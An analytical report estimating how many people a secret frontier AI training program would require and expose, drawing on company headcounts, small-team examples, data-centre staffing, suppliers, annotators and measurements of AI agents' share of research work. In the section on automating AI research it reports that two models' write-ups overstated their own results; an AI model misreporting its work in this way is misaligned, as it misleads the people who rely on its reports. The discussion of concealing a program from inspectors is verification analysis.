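Human full-time equivalents also no longer measure all the labour in a project. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### Labour needed and people exposed

An engineer who spends one week fixing a hidden program's cluster adds about 0.02 person-years of labour, but learns what the cluster is for and becomes one more person who has to keep the secret. Any of the 428 ordinary contributors to Gemini could have talked about the project, though together they make about four full-time equivalents.

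The same amount of labour can expose a secret to more or fewer people, depending on how the organizers divide the work. Fifty-seven people working full time provide about as much labour as 284 people working one day a week, with a fifth as many people who could leak. The organizers of a hidden program would therefore have good reason to employ a small permanent staff rather than borrow specialists. This is harder than it sounds, because some skills are needed only briefly. The person who negotiates a data licence or tracks down a faulty chip may have little to do for the rest of the year, and a permanent employee asked to do both jobs may do them badly.

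People can also reveal a secret project after they stop working on it. Someone who leaves a two-year project after the first month has contributed one month of labour but could reveal the project at any time in the remaining 23 months. Replacing people who leave increases the number who must keep silent without increasing the amount of work done. If a program keeps 57 posts filled for two years and a fifth of the staff leave each year, it gets the same 114 person-years of work as it would from a stable team, but about 80 people will have worked on it.

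## Company workforces and the smallest teams

A company's workforce sets an upper limit on how many of its employees could have helped train its model. For Anthropic, that limit is now about 5,300. The usual lower limit, five to ten people, comes from an OpenAI researcher's remark about a model that was then two years old.

### Headcounts at the leading companies

Anthropic employed 5,300 people in total on 30 September 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. It had employed roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

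A hidden program could do without many of these people. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026), and somebody has to find those customers, negotiate with them and answer their questions. Technical teams' share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56%, partly because the business side grew along with the company, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news summary of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). At 56%, a workforce of 5,300 would include about 3,000 technical staff and 2,300 others.

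Even 3,000 far overstates the size of a training team, because technical staff also build the apps, protect customers' data and keep the service running. The junior share of the technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, so a government recruiting from such a workforce would mostly hire experienced people, whose absence is more likely to be noticed.

Payroll is a poor guide to headcount. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or at least $1.1 million per employee per year, much of it in shares. An inspector who divided the annualized payroll by $330,000, the annual pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for earlier models, would overestimate the headcount at about 19,000 people.

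The figures for OpenAI are less exact. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI takes its staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic from company disclosures and press reports, which give headcounts less often than revenue, so any given count may be well out of date. A total for xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, would be of little use because its largest team in 2025 consisted of annotators. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 of its 1,500 annotators.

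Two Chinese companies published headcounts in their Hong Kong listing documents. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had 883 employees in June 2025, 657 of them in research and development. MiniMax had 385 that September, about 74% of them in research and development. Both research and development counts probably include people who work on products, since MiniMax runs a companion app and a video generator, and Zhipu installs models on its customers' own computers. DeepSeek doesn't publish a headcount, but the 200 or so names on its V3 report include business and compliance staff, so the list may cover nearly the whole company at that time. Chinese press reports from around the start of 2026 said Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had about 300 people.

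| Company | Date | Employees | Technical or research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 | about 3,000 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | unknown |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June 2025 | 883 | 657 |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | about 280 |
| Moonshot | early 2026 | about 300 | unknown |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | about 200 names | about 150 |

AI companies differ much less in staff numbers than in computing power. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), another Chinese summary of the company's workforce study. It must therefore have had roughly 1,800 employees in autumn 2025, about 1,000 of them technical. MiniMax and Zhipu together had about 940 people in research and development at around the same time. Yet Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's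 figures. The companies surely define technical work differently, but that could hardly hide a tenfold gap in staff. A program with a tenth of the chips might therefore need more than a tenth of the people.

The most useful headcounts date from before these companies had much to sell. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it announced GPT-4, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. The GPT-4 contributor list had roughly 280 people, equal to three-quarters of that workforce, and the 137 who helped build the model equalled 37% of it. OpenAI grew to 770 employees later that year, so a company's headcount can quickly become a poor guide to the size of the team behind a model. If 37% of Anthropic's present staff built models, about 1,900 people would do so. The true number is probably lower, since modelling teams grow more slowly than their companies.

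Anthropic's early history gives a much tighter limit. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and released the first version of Claude that March. Claude was weaker than GPT-4, but few other companies had anything close. About 100 people, including staff who handled money and contracts, were therefore enough to build a model near the frontier, though several of them already had experience from training GPT-3 at OpenAI.

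### Could five to ten people rebuild GPT-4?

In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation about how it had trained GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said GPT-4 had taken "hundreds of people" and asked three colleagues how small a team could retrain it by then. Alex Paino, who had helped lead the pre-training of GPT-4.5, thought five to ten people could probably do it.

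Altman's "hundreds" agrees well with the contributor list and with the size of the company in early 2023. Paino also had some evidence for his number. While preparing GPT-4.5, OpenAI used many of the same tools and methods to train GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability, and he recalled that this run needed far fewer people. OpenAI has not said how many. GPT-4o's contributor list doesn't give the number either, because it also includes people who worked on audio, images, safety and the rest of the product.

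The claim depends on Paino's team having OpenAI's training code, which other engineers had already debugged on larger runs, and a working cluster, with someone else replacing broken parts. The team would also need a clean dataset, and 77 people worked on data for GPT-4. Finally, the team would already know which design to use, so it could skip most of the experiments that led to it.

Most importantly, the five to ten people would have done it before. People with that experience are scarce, and even less experienced researchers are expensive. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

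Retraining GPT-4 is also a smaller task than producing the finished model. Paino was talking about a pre-training team. A finished model would still need people to test it, run it, and do the reinforcement learning and alignment, which 71 people worked on for the original.

If one person must always be on duty during a training run, each member of a five-person team spends about 34 of the week's 168 hours watching it. With ten people, that falls to 17 hours. OpenAI credited 24 people with watching the GPT-4 run and fixing it. Better software has since made runs more stable, and AI agents can take some of the shifts, so five people may be enough now, though a team that small has little room for illness or for a problem that none of them has seen before.

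Daniel Selsam, another researcher in the conversation, pointed out that just knowing something is possible helps enormously. Any hidden program already has that advantage because of the models on the market. The other advantages are much harder to get. A foreign government would have to steal the code and the data, and if it could do that, it could probably also steal the finished model and wouldn't need to train one.

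Paino's number best fits a frontier company that secretly trains a model on its own cluster. Such a company already has the code, the data and ten suitable engineers. Its remaining difficulty would be colleagues asking why the chips were unavailable.

### Tülu 3, with twenty people or with four

Nobody has tried the GPT-4 experiment in public. The closest example is Tülu 3, a much smaller project that Nathan Lambert describes in Interconnects from his own experience at the Allen Institute.

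Between mid-July and 21 November 2024, its 20-odd authors used 100 to 600 chips at a time and scored about 1,000 checkpoints, including some of other developers' models. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to train in less than a day, and only a handful used the largest model, which had 405 billion. Lambert thinks a team that did this work all year would have finished about a month sooner, because starting up and preparing a release take time.

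If 20 people had worked full time throughout, they would have put in seven person-years. Lambert thinks two to four engineers could now repeat the approach. That is a fifth to a tenth as many people, roughly in line with his tenfold rule for frontier work. But the estimate and the rule are both his own judgement, so their agreement isn't independent support for the rule.

The Tülu team needed fewer people mainly because it started from the Llama 3.1 models, which Meta had already pre-trained. Meta credited 529 people on the Llama 3 report. The 20 authors relied on their work, as would the hypothetical four engineers.

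A frontier company's post-training is also harder to manage. The Tülu team tracked about ten evaluations, while frontier laboratories track hundreds, and improving the result on one can worsen the result on another. Lambert says nobody has settled on a good way to handle these trade-offs. He says computing power is the main bottleneck in such projects, ahead of a shortage of people willing to run one tedious data experiment after another. A government with too few chips therefore couldn't make up for the shortage just by hiring.

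Some of his advice would suit a hidden program. He recommends putting a small team in one room, training few models, and isolating the team from the company's other goals. He would also keep long-term research in a separate group, because the people who train models plan only one or two models ahead. A program building a single model could leave that group out, but one trying to stay at the frontier for several years would need it or would have to keep taking ideas from elsewhere.

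### What small teams have trained

Several organizations far smaller than OpenAI have trained large models from scratch since the start of 2025. Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, may be the most extreme case. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for each token. Pre-training took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Arcee says the whole Trinity family, which includes smaller models, cost $20 million.

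A standard approximation makes it possible to compare such models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Trinity Large learned from 17 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion operations, or 1.3 trillion trillion. The table gives the same calculation for Olmo 3 and Kimi K2. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. The figure for DeepSeek's R1 is Epoch AI's estimate. For comparison, Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is 40 trillion trillion operations.

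| Model | People | Computation (trillion trillion operations) | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | about 200 names | 4 | similar to o1 in mathematics, four months after o1's preview |
| Kimi K2 | company of about 300 | 3 | seven points behind Claude Sonnet 4 on a software-repair test |
| Trinity Large | company of about 30 | 1.3 | comparable to Llama 4 Maverick, which was nine months older |
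| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 67 authors | 1.2 | among the best open models of its size, well below the frontier |

The two models that came close to the frontier belong to organizations with hundreds of people. Trinity Large was much further behind, since Llama 4 Maverick was not a frontier model even when new. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the larger teams also used two or three times as much computing power, which alone could explain the difference. Still, no team of 30 appears to have released a general-purpose model at the frontier in these two years.

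Arcee's headcount of 30 also understates the labour involved. DatologyAI prepared the training data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of AI-generated text, and Prime Intellect supplied the cluster. Arcee in effect bought two of the things that Paino's five to ten people would already have.

### What they borrow

All four teams relied on earlier work by other developers, and a hidden program would get some of that work more easily than the rest.

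Published methods are the easiest to copy. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on the one DeepSeek had described for V3. Arcee trained Trinity Large with Muon, an algorithm that independent researchers had published in 2024. Developers borrow from one another, and DeepSeek has contributed at least as much as it has taken. It invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power and that many others now use. Large companies read these papers too, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

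Open weights, the parameters of a finished model that anyone can download, save far more work because they replace pre-training. Tülu 3 depended on them completely. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, which showed how much a borrowed model can gain. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%.

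Developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models. The Olmo team openly used a large and a small Qwen model to generate many of the pairs of better and worse answers for its post-training. Other cases are in dispute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. Anthropic also disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and Fried mentions some outside experts who attribute much of that to distillation.

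If the accusations are right, some Chinese companies have small staffs partly because Anthropic's employees had already done some of the work. That can't be the only reason, because a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts at problems to learn to reason, and a company has to build the software and practice problems for this itself.

A secret program's staff could read papers and download open weights without revealing why. Buying billions of tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI would be riskier, because both companies try to detect customers who do this, and they could reserve their best models for buyers they trust. The program would also lose much of what researchers learn from gossip and from colleagues hired from competitors, which Epoch AI thinks are two of the main ways knowledge spreads between laboratories. Its own staff would have to rediscover some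 of that knowledge.

Borrowing also takes time, because even a team that understood a new model the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leaders kept improving theirs. A few dozen people might be enough for a hidden program that had the chips and could accept being a year or so behind, provided other developers kept publishing. DeepSeek and Moonshot needed organizations of 200 to 300 people to get closer to the leaders than that.

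## Builders, operators, suppliers and data workers

A few dozen people can train a model only if others have supplied a working data centre, which takes thousands more people. Contributor lists leave out nearly all of them, including the Microsoft staff who worked on GPT-4's infrastructure. Yet each of these people can see some part of a secret program, such as a large building, a power contract, a shipment of chips or the model's answers.

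### Building and running Stargate and Colossus

Fairly good public figures are available for two of the largest AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI trains and runs models at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe put up the buildings and the software company Oracle owns the chips. xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX, built two data centres called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The power and chip figures below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

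| Site | Builders | Permanent staff | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | 6,400 to 9,000 at the peak | 1,000 planned | 824 MW | equal to 1.0 million H100s |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | up to 800 local workers a day | at least 44; over 500 promised | 300 MW planned | 200,000 in December 2024 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | unknown | unknown | 946 MW or more | equal to 1.1 million H100s |

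Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to a separate Epoch AI list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers in Abilene in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In a fact sheet that September, Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 on site every day. Oracle's latest figure is 9,000 construction jobs (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026). That may include every construction job the project created, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the number of workers on site at the peak.

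Estimates of Abilene's permanent staff vary much more, from 57 to 1,700. The developers guaranteed only 57 jobs, while the city's development agency expected 100 from the first phase. Construction Owners, a trade publication, gives about 300 for the finished site. Oracle promised nearly 1,700 in a fact sheet, but that included a neighbouring expansion, which Microsoft later took over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. By August 2026, Oracle expected 1,000.

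Companies have a reason to announce high job numbers, because cities give tax breaks in return for jobs, and Abilene gave Stargate an 85% tax abatement. But two rules of thumb suggest that 1,000 is not far off. Microsoft says it hires about 50 people for each data-centre building, which would mean 400 for Abilene's eight buildings. A Virginia legislative commission found about one worker per 5,000 square feet, which would mean 800 for Abilene's four million square feet. Both figures appear in Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, a newsletter article critical of xAI. The real number is probably between 400 and 1,000.

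The Memphis figures are worse. The Chamber promised more than 500 jobs, but at the end of 2024 only 44 people belonged to the pension plan of the xAI affiliate that managed Colossus. Other staff may have belonged to the parent company's plan, so 44 is a minimum. About a year later, Oligarch Watch identified 99 people online who seemed to work there, also a minimum. In 2026 xAI said it employed almost 3,000 people in Memphis, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*, but that total includes construction workers and cooks.

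Building a large data centre takes many more people than running it. Meta expects more than 4,000 builders at the peak of a project in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 employees afterwards, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). These counts understate how many people pass through a site. In October 2026, SpaceX was offering its employees extra pay to spend six weeks at its Memphis-area computing sites, according to *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (EconoTimes, 2026). If a new person fills a post every six weeks, nearly nine people in that post learn about the site in a year.

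Builders can see that the building is enormous and has unusual amounts of wiring and cooling, and they talk about it. An employee at an Abilene brewery told Hunt and colleagues that customers from out of town often say they are in town for the data centre. People who never speak to a builder also notice the influx of workers. Average rent in Abilene rose nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and many residents blame the thousands of workers who moved in. In March 2026, Epoch AI judged from satellite images that two finished-looking buildings were not yet in full use, partly because fewer workers' cars were parked beside them than beside the two already running.

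Builders at a commercial site usually know what they are building. SpaceXAI's *Electrician, Construction (Colossus)* (2026), a job advertisement, begins with the company's mission to create AI systems. The people running a hidden program could tell builders that the site was an ordinary data centre for business software.

The technicians who install the computers learn more, because they handle the chips and can see how densely the cables connect them. At Colossus, some of them worked for a subcontractor that brought in people from across the country. According to Oligarch Watch, the xAI affiliate sued one technician for taking photographs inside the building and posting them online. His employment agreement had forbidden this, so a signed promise of silence was not enough to prevent a leak, even at a site whose existence was public.

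### What operators do during a training run

Once a data centre is running, its staff maintain the power, cooling and network, guard the doors and replace broken parts. The best public record of how often parts break during a large training run comes from Meta, where Grattafiori and colleagues logged every interruption over 54 days of pre-training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 chips.

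They recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected and happened about once every three hours. The chips work in step, so one failure can force the whole computation to restart.

Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Problems with the graphics chips (GPUs) and their memory alone caused 58.7%. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant manual work. Meta's software handled the rest, and the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

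The figure of three understates how often people touched the machines, because software can move a computation away from a broken chip but a technician still has to replace the chip. Meta doesn't say how many technicians did this. It also took skilled engineers to write that software. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs that used 941 chips on average, found that 89.9% of failures required someone to read the logs by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that a team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had to resubmit its job by hand each time an error stopped it, though the report notes that standard software can automate this. A hidden program without Meta's tools would therefore need more engineers on call, and those engineers would know what they were fixing.

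Bigger clusters fail more often. Crusoe disclosed that each Abilene building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 400,000 across the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. If one computation used all of them and they failed as often as Meta's did, it would be interrupted every eight minutes. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have about five unexpected interruptions a day, which a few technicians on each shift could handle. These estimates are rough because newer chips may fail more or less often.

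Operators see different things. A guard sees who comes and goes, and a technician replacing a memory module sees a rack number and an error code. Neither needs to know whether the machines are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Some faults are harder to investigate without knowing that the computers are training a model. A chip can produce wrong results without reporting an error, so ByteDance's system checks for fivefold jumps in measures of training progress, including the model's error rate. An engineer who investigates one of these jumps sees how a model's training is going.

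### Suppliers of chips and electricity

A chip supplier knows how many chips a customer buys and where they are shipped, unless the customer buys through intermediaries. A large order is easy to recognize. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, so one Abilene building needs about 700 racks. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in January 2025, according to its annual report, but most of them never see an order. Those who could expose a customer work in sales, shipping and technical support, and Nvidia doesn't publish how many of them work on any one account.

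*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors concentrate on chips and their supply chain rather than on searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and a program could spread its training over several sites, none of which would stand out to neighbours or in satellite images. A supplier that added up the orders would still see how many chips the program had bought.

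Sales records don't show where the chips ended up, however. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired AI chips equal to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The data centres it had identified by the following March held the equivalent of 5.2 million, or 26% of the total. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so most of the remaining chips are probably in smaller data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Those chips could still include a hidden program's, which could need well under 1% of them.

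An electricity company sees the contract, the new substation and how much power the site uses, and it may also see signs of training. Grattafiori and colleagues found that a data centre's demand can change by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of chips pause together to save a checkpoint, or when a run starts or stops. Serving a model to customers doesn't usually make all the chips stop and start at once. An engineer at the electricity company who knew the pattern might recognize it, though batteries on site could smooth out some of the swings. There are no good figures for how many employees at an electricity company work on one customer's connection.

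A program can avoid depending on the electricity company by generating its own power, as SpaceXAI did for Colossus 2, but it then needs other outsiders to make the gas turbines, supply the gas and operate the plant. SpaceX planned to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, according to The Decoder. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI posts more than 100 jobs in Memphis area* lists power plant operations among the vacancies in September 2026.

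Neighbours and regulators also noticed the plant, which is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes black fabric on the fence and a $7 million sound wall that does little to keep the noise out of nearby homes. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Residents could hear the plant without knowing how large it was. A government could silence its own regulators more easily than SpaceXAI could, but it would still have to deal with the noise.

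Cooling is hard to hide for a similar reason. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images of the large chillers that keep the chips from overheating. The companies that make and install the chillers know their capacity.

### People who talk to the unfinished model

Contractors who write or grade training data may never go near a data centre, but unlike the people who build one, they see the model itself. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 talked with unfinished versions of the model. For each prompt, they saw answers from two versions, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. They could also rewrite the chosen answer or ask the model to improve it.

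Meta repeated this in six rounds and trained a better model after each. As the model improved, Meta gave the annotators harder prompts. An annotator who stayed for several rounds could tell roughly how fast the model was improving, but would not learn how many parameters it had or where its chips were. Annotators hired by an outside company might not even know who owned the model.

The number of annotators has ranged from about 30 on DeepSeek's V3 list to the 1,500 xAI once employed. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors. That figure covers many customers and projects, so it can't be added to the staff of any one model.

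A hidden program could manage with far fewer data workers than the large commercial developers use. Meta already used models to generate most of its examples of good answers, and people mainly to write prompts and compare responses. A program could also copy public datasets or have a few dozen of its own employees do the grading. If it hired outsiders, it could tell them they were testing an ordinary commercial chatbot, which would be close enough to the truth to be believable. But an annotator who noticed unusual abilities in an unnamed chatbot might tell a friend about them.

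### Using a data centre that already exists

Most of the people in these counts are needed because the data centre is new. A program that takes over part of an existing data centre needs no construction crew. It may not need a new power contract or chip shipment either, and satellite images would show the same buildings as before.

A hidden program could build a small data centre, but using an existing one would take considerably fewer extra people. At 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites begin to detect sites reliably, a new data centre would need about 80 to 110 builders at the peak of construction and 12 permanent staff if it employed people in proportion to Abilene. Twelve people working 40 hours a week could keep fewer than three on duty around the clock, which is probably too few. Microsoft's figure of 50 people per building may be closer. A program that used 10 megawatts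 at Abilene would take little more than 1% of the site's power, and the technicians who look after those chips already work there.

Someone still has to assign the chips to the program. At Abilene that would involve Oracle, which owns the chips, and OpenAI, which uses them. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor, and any of them might ask why it had lost capacity. The Salamandra team had its cluster largely to itself at first, but had to queue for machines once the cluster opened to other users. A secret run on a shared cluster would cause the same delays for everyone else, and the administrators would see which account was responsible.

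Hiding a training run among other customers gets harder as the run gets larger. The roughly 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would be less than 2% of Abilene's computing power. But in late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years, about two and a half times what the whole site has now. A program on that scale would leave no room for other customers, so it could not be hidden among them.

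xAI converted a former factory to house the first Colossus and had it running in 122 days. In August 2025, a local manager said that up to 800 people from the Memphis area could be working there on a given day. That figure excludes workers from elsewhere, but it is far below the number at Abilene. The company then bought another building in Southaven for a third data centre. In January, the Mississippi governor's office announced the project in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) and said xAI expected to start operations there in February.

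Using an existing building hides much of the construction, but the site still needs electricity. In Southaven, the turbines that generated it caused most of the noise and legal trouble. A government that wanted to avoid attention would do better with a closed smelter or a working supercomputer centre, where the electricity company is already used to supplying that much power.

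## How far AI reduces the need for human researchers

Most of the headcounts so far come from 2023 to 2025, when people still did nearly all the research and wrote much of the code themselves. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do a large part of that work at the leading companies. A project with good agents could therefore need fewer people than the older lists suggest. It is hard to say how many fewer, because developers measure code, tasks and agents' running time rather than the number of people needed.

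### What the developers measured

Anthropic said in its October 2026 share-sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, and the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure the time they spend doing that.

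Anthropic had tried to measure more than code a month earlier, in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude studied how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI.

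By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy. The measure's obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own role. Written records also miss some work, such as decisions managers make in conversation.

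OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The ratio had been below one until June and reached 5.7 by November. The August ratio doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people, because an agent can spend all night on an idea that a researcher would have dropped after ten minutes. People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

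Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements.

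### What outsiders found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

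The estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so readers can't check the reasoning. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

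Controlled trials would be easier to interpret, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and judged the result unreliable, mainly because more developers, probably those AI helps most, refused to take part if they had to work without it.

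*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of a researcher's job, choosing experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That matters to a secret program, which may have few chips to spare for experiments.

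AI models did much worse at inventing a method. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of how well they can invent one.

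Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. The sample is very small, but the outcome fits the others. AI does well when someone has defined the problem and a score shows whether an attempt worked, and much worse when a researcher has to judge whether a result means anything.

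A program that copies published methods can mostly avoid the second kind of work. One that wants to overtake the leading companies can't.

### From code to people

When the 90% figure was still a forecast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive once it came true, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. If all the code were equally useful and engineers did nothing but code, AI writing 90% of it could have made them ten times as productive.

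Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made the most careful attempt at a conversion. It starts from an earlier Anthropic figure, that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The simplest version treats research as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes each researcher 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times as productive.

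The estimated increase in output barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move most of their time to other tasks, so the eightfold rise in code implies that AI made an hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That frees so much time that output still rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend 83% of their time on it, AI makes each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive, and output rises 2.91-fold.

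Kwa's larger worry is that the new code is worse or wordier than the old. Developers in METR's early trial wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to make by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

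The 45-fold figure from October can't be converted in the same way. In Kwa's equations, it gives a factor of anywhere from 3.7 to 12, depending on how easily code replaces other work. The two code counts may have been measured differently, but Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have become several times as useful from one quarter to the next, so lines of code are now a poor guide to how many people the work needs.

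Research also needs chips, so progress rises less than researchers' productivity. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. By this formula, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make 1.77 times the progress with the same chips, and they must be 3.5 times as productive to double it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a higher guess of about fivefold for doubling progress, and cites another model that implies about eightfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe.

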